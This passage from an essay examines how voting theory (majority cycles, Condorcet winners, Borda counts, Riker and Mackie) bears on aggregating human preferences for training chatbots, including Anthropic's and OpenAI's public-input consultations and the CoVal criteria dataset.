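No annotator proposed the compromise in the last row. It came from adding together answers to two different questions, so it would be a mistake to read it as a public judgement about how cautious a chatbot should be.

### Are cycles inevitable when there are many answers?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, ties aside, a set of scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no majority cycle. In a cycle, each answer would need a higher score than the next, and the last a higher score than the first, which is impossible. If there is no cycle, one answer beats all the others and can have the highest score, one of the remaining answers beats the rest and can have the second highest, and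 so on. Training will not necessarily find those scores. The three answers about lending money formed no cycle, and B still came out ahead of A.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The reason is easiest to see under impartial culture, the assumption that every ranking is equally likely. Three annotators then have a 5.6 per cent chance of forming a cycle over any three answers. If thirty answers are divided into ten separate sets of three, the chance that no set contains a cycle is about 56 per cent. With 300 answers, which make 100 sets, it is about 0.3 per cent.

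Mackie's objection that real preferences are not random applies to this calculation. Liu and colleagues recognise that impartial culture can be unrealistic, so they prove a similar result for what they call the Luce model, in which every answer has a weight. An annotator draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. If A has twice the weight of B, each annotator has a two-thirds chance of ranking A above B.

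This is less random than impartial culture, but the theorem requires all the weights to stay within fixed limits, however many answers there are. With thousands of answers, many must therefore have nearly equal weights, and annotators will rank those almost at random.

The annotators in the Luce model also all draw from the same weights, so they have no lasting disagreement. In a very large population, if no two answers had equal weights, the answer with the greater weight would win every majority comparison, and the majority ranking would follow the weights without any cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a fixed number of annotators, perhaps three or five, about more and more answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mistakenly reports the opposite, that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows.

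So Mackie's objection still applies. The theorem's finding that a small panel cannot consistently rank a huge number of similar answers is a problem for training, but it does not show that the public lacks a consistent preference. Many of the cycles may also involve different wordings of the same advice, and Mackie told Levmore that a cycle among nearly identical options does little harm.

Liu and colleagues estimate that, with only three answers, about 6 per cent of the possible ways to divide annotators among the six rankings produce a cycle, which they consider a substantial risk. But their estimate treats every division as equally likely. Barbaro and Kurella found that cycles among three parties or candidates were far rarer in the national surveys they studied.

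Liu and colleagues favour another method, Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to give answers that do as well as possible against any rival, without using scores. If there is a Condorcet winner, the chatbot always gives that answer. Otherwise it varies between at least three answers, and in a perfectly even three-way cycle it would give each one a third of the time.

This seems a sensible way to handle a cycle, because it doesn't present any one answer as the winner. Liu and colleagues also present it as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51 per cent of people preferred one answer to every other, that answer would appear every time.

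### Cycles in annotators' choices

Measuring how often annotators' preferences form cycles requires several people to judge the same answers, and few datasets allow this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes its dataset, Community Alignment, as the first preference dataset in which annotators overlap on the same prompts. In it, at least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

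*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and selects a Condorcet winner when only one person judges each pair. The "majority" in each comparison is then a single annotator, so nobody can tell from the result what a majority of people would have said.

*TASTE* (2026) comes closer to measuring cycles directly. It collected designers' rankings of AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, including typography and colour accuracy. Random rankings would have produced cycles in 21.1 per cent of cases. With 80 cases per criterion, the observed rate was at or below that figure for all nine criteria and significantly below it for four.

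*TASTE* concludes that the designers shared a weak common ordering and did not belong to rival factions. The second claim is too strong, since two factions of unequal size with opposite rankings would produce no cycles. For the other five criteria, the data cannot rule out a rate of cycles as high as random rankings would give. These data are much weaker evidence against cycles than the ballot collections.

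Comparisons between whole chatbots are a little more like an election. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from different language models without scoring them. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined votes on some of the site's earlier models and found that GPT-4 beat each of the others, which made it the Condorcet winner. The votes did not fit a complete ordering of all the models, but GPT-4 still came first.

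Cycles are much more common when the "voters" are measurements of different things. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models in pairs by majority vote among three measures at a time, such as accuracy, running time and length of output. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in a standard knowledge test. The number is high partly because the method searched many combinations for any cycle. But the result suggests that combining different criteria, like helpfulness and harmlessness, may carry a greater risk of cycles than combining different people's opinions on one criterion.

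### The public constitution of 2023

A consultation is closer to a vote than annotation is, because people know they are being asked how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, ran an early one with a non-profit organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the consultation as a response to growing agreement that developers should not decide alone how language models behave.

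According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organisers asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. They sought a roughly representative sample by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, where they could vote on existing rules or add their own, so the organisers had less control over the options than with a fixed list.

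Polis also sorts participants into groups according to how they vote. The organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together each group's rate of agreement with a statement. Suppose one group contains 70 per cent of participants and another contains 30 per cent:

| Statement | Agreement in larger group | Agreement in smaller group | Overall agreement | Consensus score |
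|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Y | 95% | 30% | 75.5% | 0.285 |

Y has more support overall, but X scores higher. This rule gives the smaller group a near-veto, so the resulting constitution would be better evidence of what different groups could accept than of what a majority wanted most.

Because participants voted on one statement at a time, their votes could not form a cycle. But such votes don't show which principle should give way when two conflict. If most people approve one rule favouring honesty and another favouring kindness, their votes don't settle whether the chatbot should tell someone a hurtful truth.

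Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public's rules agreed with the company's in-house constitution in some areas and differed in others, and that the company trained a new system on the public version. Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from the project to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Participants could keep a rule out of the public constitution by voting against it, but they could not remove one from Anthropic's own.

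### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English. Each participant read 5 to 20 invented prompts and ranked four possible answers to each, but did not review the Model Spec itself.

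OpenAI chose the prompts. For each one, it generated three answers meant to represent different realistic opinions about the best response, and added a fourth from GPT-4o. Participants explained their rankings, scored criteria that OpenAI had prepared, and wrote some of their own.

OpenAI compared the rankings with the Model Spec by having a language model rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with this ranker about 80 per cent of the time on average. Most of the larger disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

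The 80 per cent agreement is encouraging for OpenAI, but it depends on how the ranker interpreted the Model Spec, which can be read in more than one way. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preference data probably influenced that interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the ranker had already learned about people's preferences rather than from the text.

OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. In one method, a language model suggested changes and kept those that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher suggested changes after reading the responses, and a language model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. Internal reviewers made the final decisions, weighing the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and risks that participants could not see from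 a single prompt. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed some and set others aside.

So no voting rule determined the result. Participants influenced which proposals the reviewers considered, but they could not reject a proposal or insist on one. OpenAI also says it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

### Criteria written by the crowd

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) examined the same study's criteria instead of its rankings. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

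Hitzig and colleagues combined these ratings in two ways. The full version keeps every usable criterion, even those that conflict. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so an average of 5 from 16 people counts as much as a 10 from one person. The number of raters matters because when a participant wrote a criterion, no one else rated it.

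The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version contained positively rated criteria both for avoiding religious commentary and for including relevant Islamic context, but the core version kept neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

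The researchers tested the criteria on 140 prompts with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When participants compared two answers, they preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the group's overall ranking on about three quarters of the pairs. The researchers produced this ranking by averaging each answer's position across participants, which is equivalent to the Borda count.

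OpenAI published the data and did not present the criteria as its own policy. Hitzig and colleagues come close to Riker's first premise when they write that "different prompts, populations, and aggregation choices lead to different rubrics and different scores". They treat this as a reason to publish the data so others can examine it and try other methods, which seems a better response than declaring the results meaningless.

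| | Public constitution, 2023 | Model Spec study, 2025 | CoVal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 Americans | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | The 2025 participants, plus 297 new people for the test |
| Who wrote the options | Organisers and participants | OpenAI, using its models | OpenAI and participants |
| What selected the results | Agreement across opinion groups | Researchers, a language model and internal review | Average ratings and a check for compatibility |
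| What the developer did | Trained a new system and later took up one principle | Adopted some changes | Published the dataset |
| What participants could reject | Rules in the public version only | Nothing | Nothing with binding effect |

### Public input as a veto

Applied to AI, Riker's view of elections implies that public input could serve at most as a veto. The consultations fall short of that standard because none let the public stop a developer from doing something.

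OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* nevertheless presents collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms that could "help keep humanity in control". But participants in the 2025 study had little control compared with Ingham's taxi passenger, because they could say what they wanted but OpenAI decided what to do.

A developer could create a real veto by asking participants a yes-or-no question about each proposed change and promising not to adopt any that a majority rejected. This would rule out cycles and strategic voting, but the developer would still control the agenda by choosing which changes to propose.

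The 2025 study already collected something similar. According to *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which reused its rankings, participants could mark an answer as unacceptable. A developer might promise to avoid any kind of answer that, say, 30 per cent of people mark as unacceptable. But on a divisive subject, each of the four answers might offend a different 30 per cent. The promise would then rule out all four, and the developer would again have to decide.

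Developers also have a reasonable argument against a binding veto. People who judge one conversation at a time may not see that a permissive rule would help someone manipulate thousands of voters, a risk OpenAI considered in its review. Near-unanimous objections may be a safer basis for a veto, and Riker made an exception for votes with "substantial unanimity".

Even a binding veto on rules would differ from the veto Riker had in mind, which works because officials fear losing their jobs. Annotators and survey participants can't remove a company's managers. Customers can stop using a chatbot and legislators can regulate it, but they can do this whether or not the company consults the public. A company that loses customers also may not know whether they disliked its rules or its prices.

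### A stable majority as evidence

Mackie's position is more favourable to public input than Riker's. If most people prefer one answer over every alternative, and the preference doesn't depend on a trick, that is evidence of what they want. It can be good evidence even if some participants misreport their preferences and another voting rule would sometimes give a different result.

The stability of the majority matters. One can check whether the same answer wins under both the Borda count and pairwise majority voting, and whether it still wins with other participants or a longer list of answers. In the example about lending money, a majority clearly wants A but B wins the Borda count, so a high score for B would be poor evidence of a majority preference.

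The test of CoVal modestly supports Mackie. People who had not taken part in the original study tended to prefer answers that met its criteria, so the criteria did not merely reflect the original participants' peculiarities. But the new answers were rewritten versions of the original participants' favourites, and OpenAI had supplied the starting material. The result is therefore weak evidence of what people would have chosen from a very different set of answers.

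Deliberation could also change what the majority wants. OpenAI's participants judged each case without weighing one principle against another, such as a preference for fewer restrictions on erotica against the safety of children. In the deliberative polls that List and colleagues studied, discussion often changed the Condorcet winner. People's first reactions may be consistent and still differ from what they would want after hearing the arguments.

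People can also prefer an answer without supporting the rule behind it. Someone may rank an answer first because it is short or kind, while the developer takes the ranking as support for political neutrality. OpenAI asked participants for explanations, which helps, but it concedes that inferring a general rule from particular conversations is inexact. Asking participants about the proposed rule itself would provide better evidence.

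Which question people think they are answering also matters. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* explains that participants could give one ranking for their personal preferences and another for what they thought would be best for the world. The second is closer to the judgement about the common good that epistemic democrats want from voters. If the two rankings lead to different answers, each answer may have a stable majority, and the developer still has to decide which to follow.

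### Where the comparison with elections fails

Citizens have a right to vote and normally get one vote each, whereas developers choose their annotators, and someone who judges 20 prompts contributes four times as many rankings as someone who judges 5. A sample of annotators can still be good evidence of public opinion, as a poll can, but it would not give the developer the public's permission to act, even if Mackie were right about what a majority shows.

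An election also decides only between the options on the ballot, whereas a reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen, to questions that nobody asked during training. Those scores predict what people would prefer, and they may be wrong even if the original comparisons were sincere and contained no cycle. This problem differs from Riker's worry that a count could misrepresent the votes, because people may not have voted on the matter.

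However, AI developers can answer Riker better than most governments can in one respect, because they can collect complete rankings and publish them without names, as OpenAI has done. In the cases of 1846, 1860 and 1956, researchers had to guess at missing comparisons. With complete published rankings, other people can look for cycles or apply another rule, although they still can't be sure that every ranking was sincere.

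Public input on a chatbot's behaviour also doesn't always have to produce a single winner. A country can have only one president at a time, but a chatbot could recommend a course of action to users who want advice and set out the arguments for those who don't. OpenAI says that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone and that it is investing in personalisation for this reason. When people's choices affect only themselves, personalisation removes much of the reason to combine their preferences.

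Personalisation works less well for rules that protect other people. Someone who wants help manipulating an election cannot reasonably expect a chatbot to provide it just because they want it. These limits have to apply to everyone, and one set of default settings has to serve all the users who never change them. A developer still has to choose between incompatible answers in both cases, and the disagreement between Riker and Mackie applies most directly to these choices.
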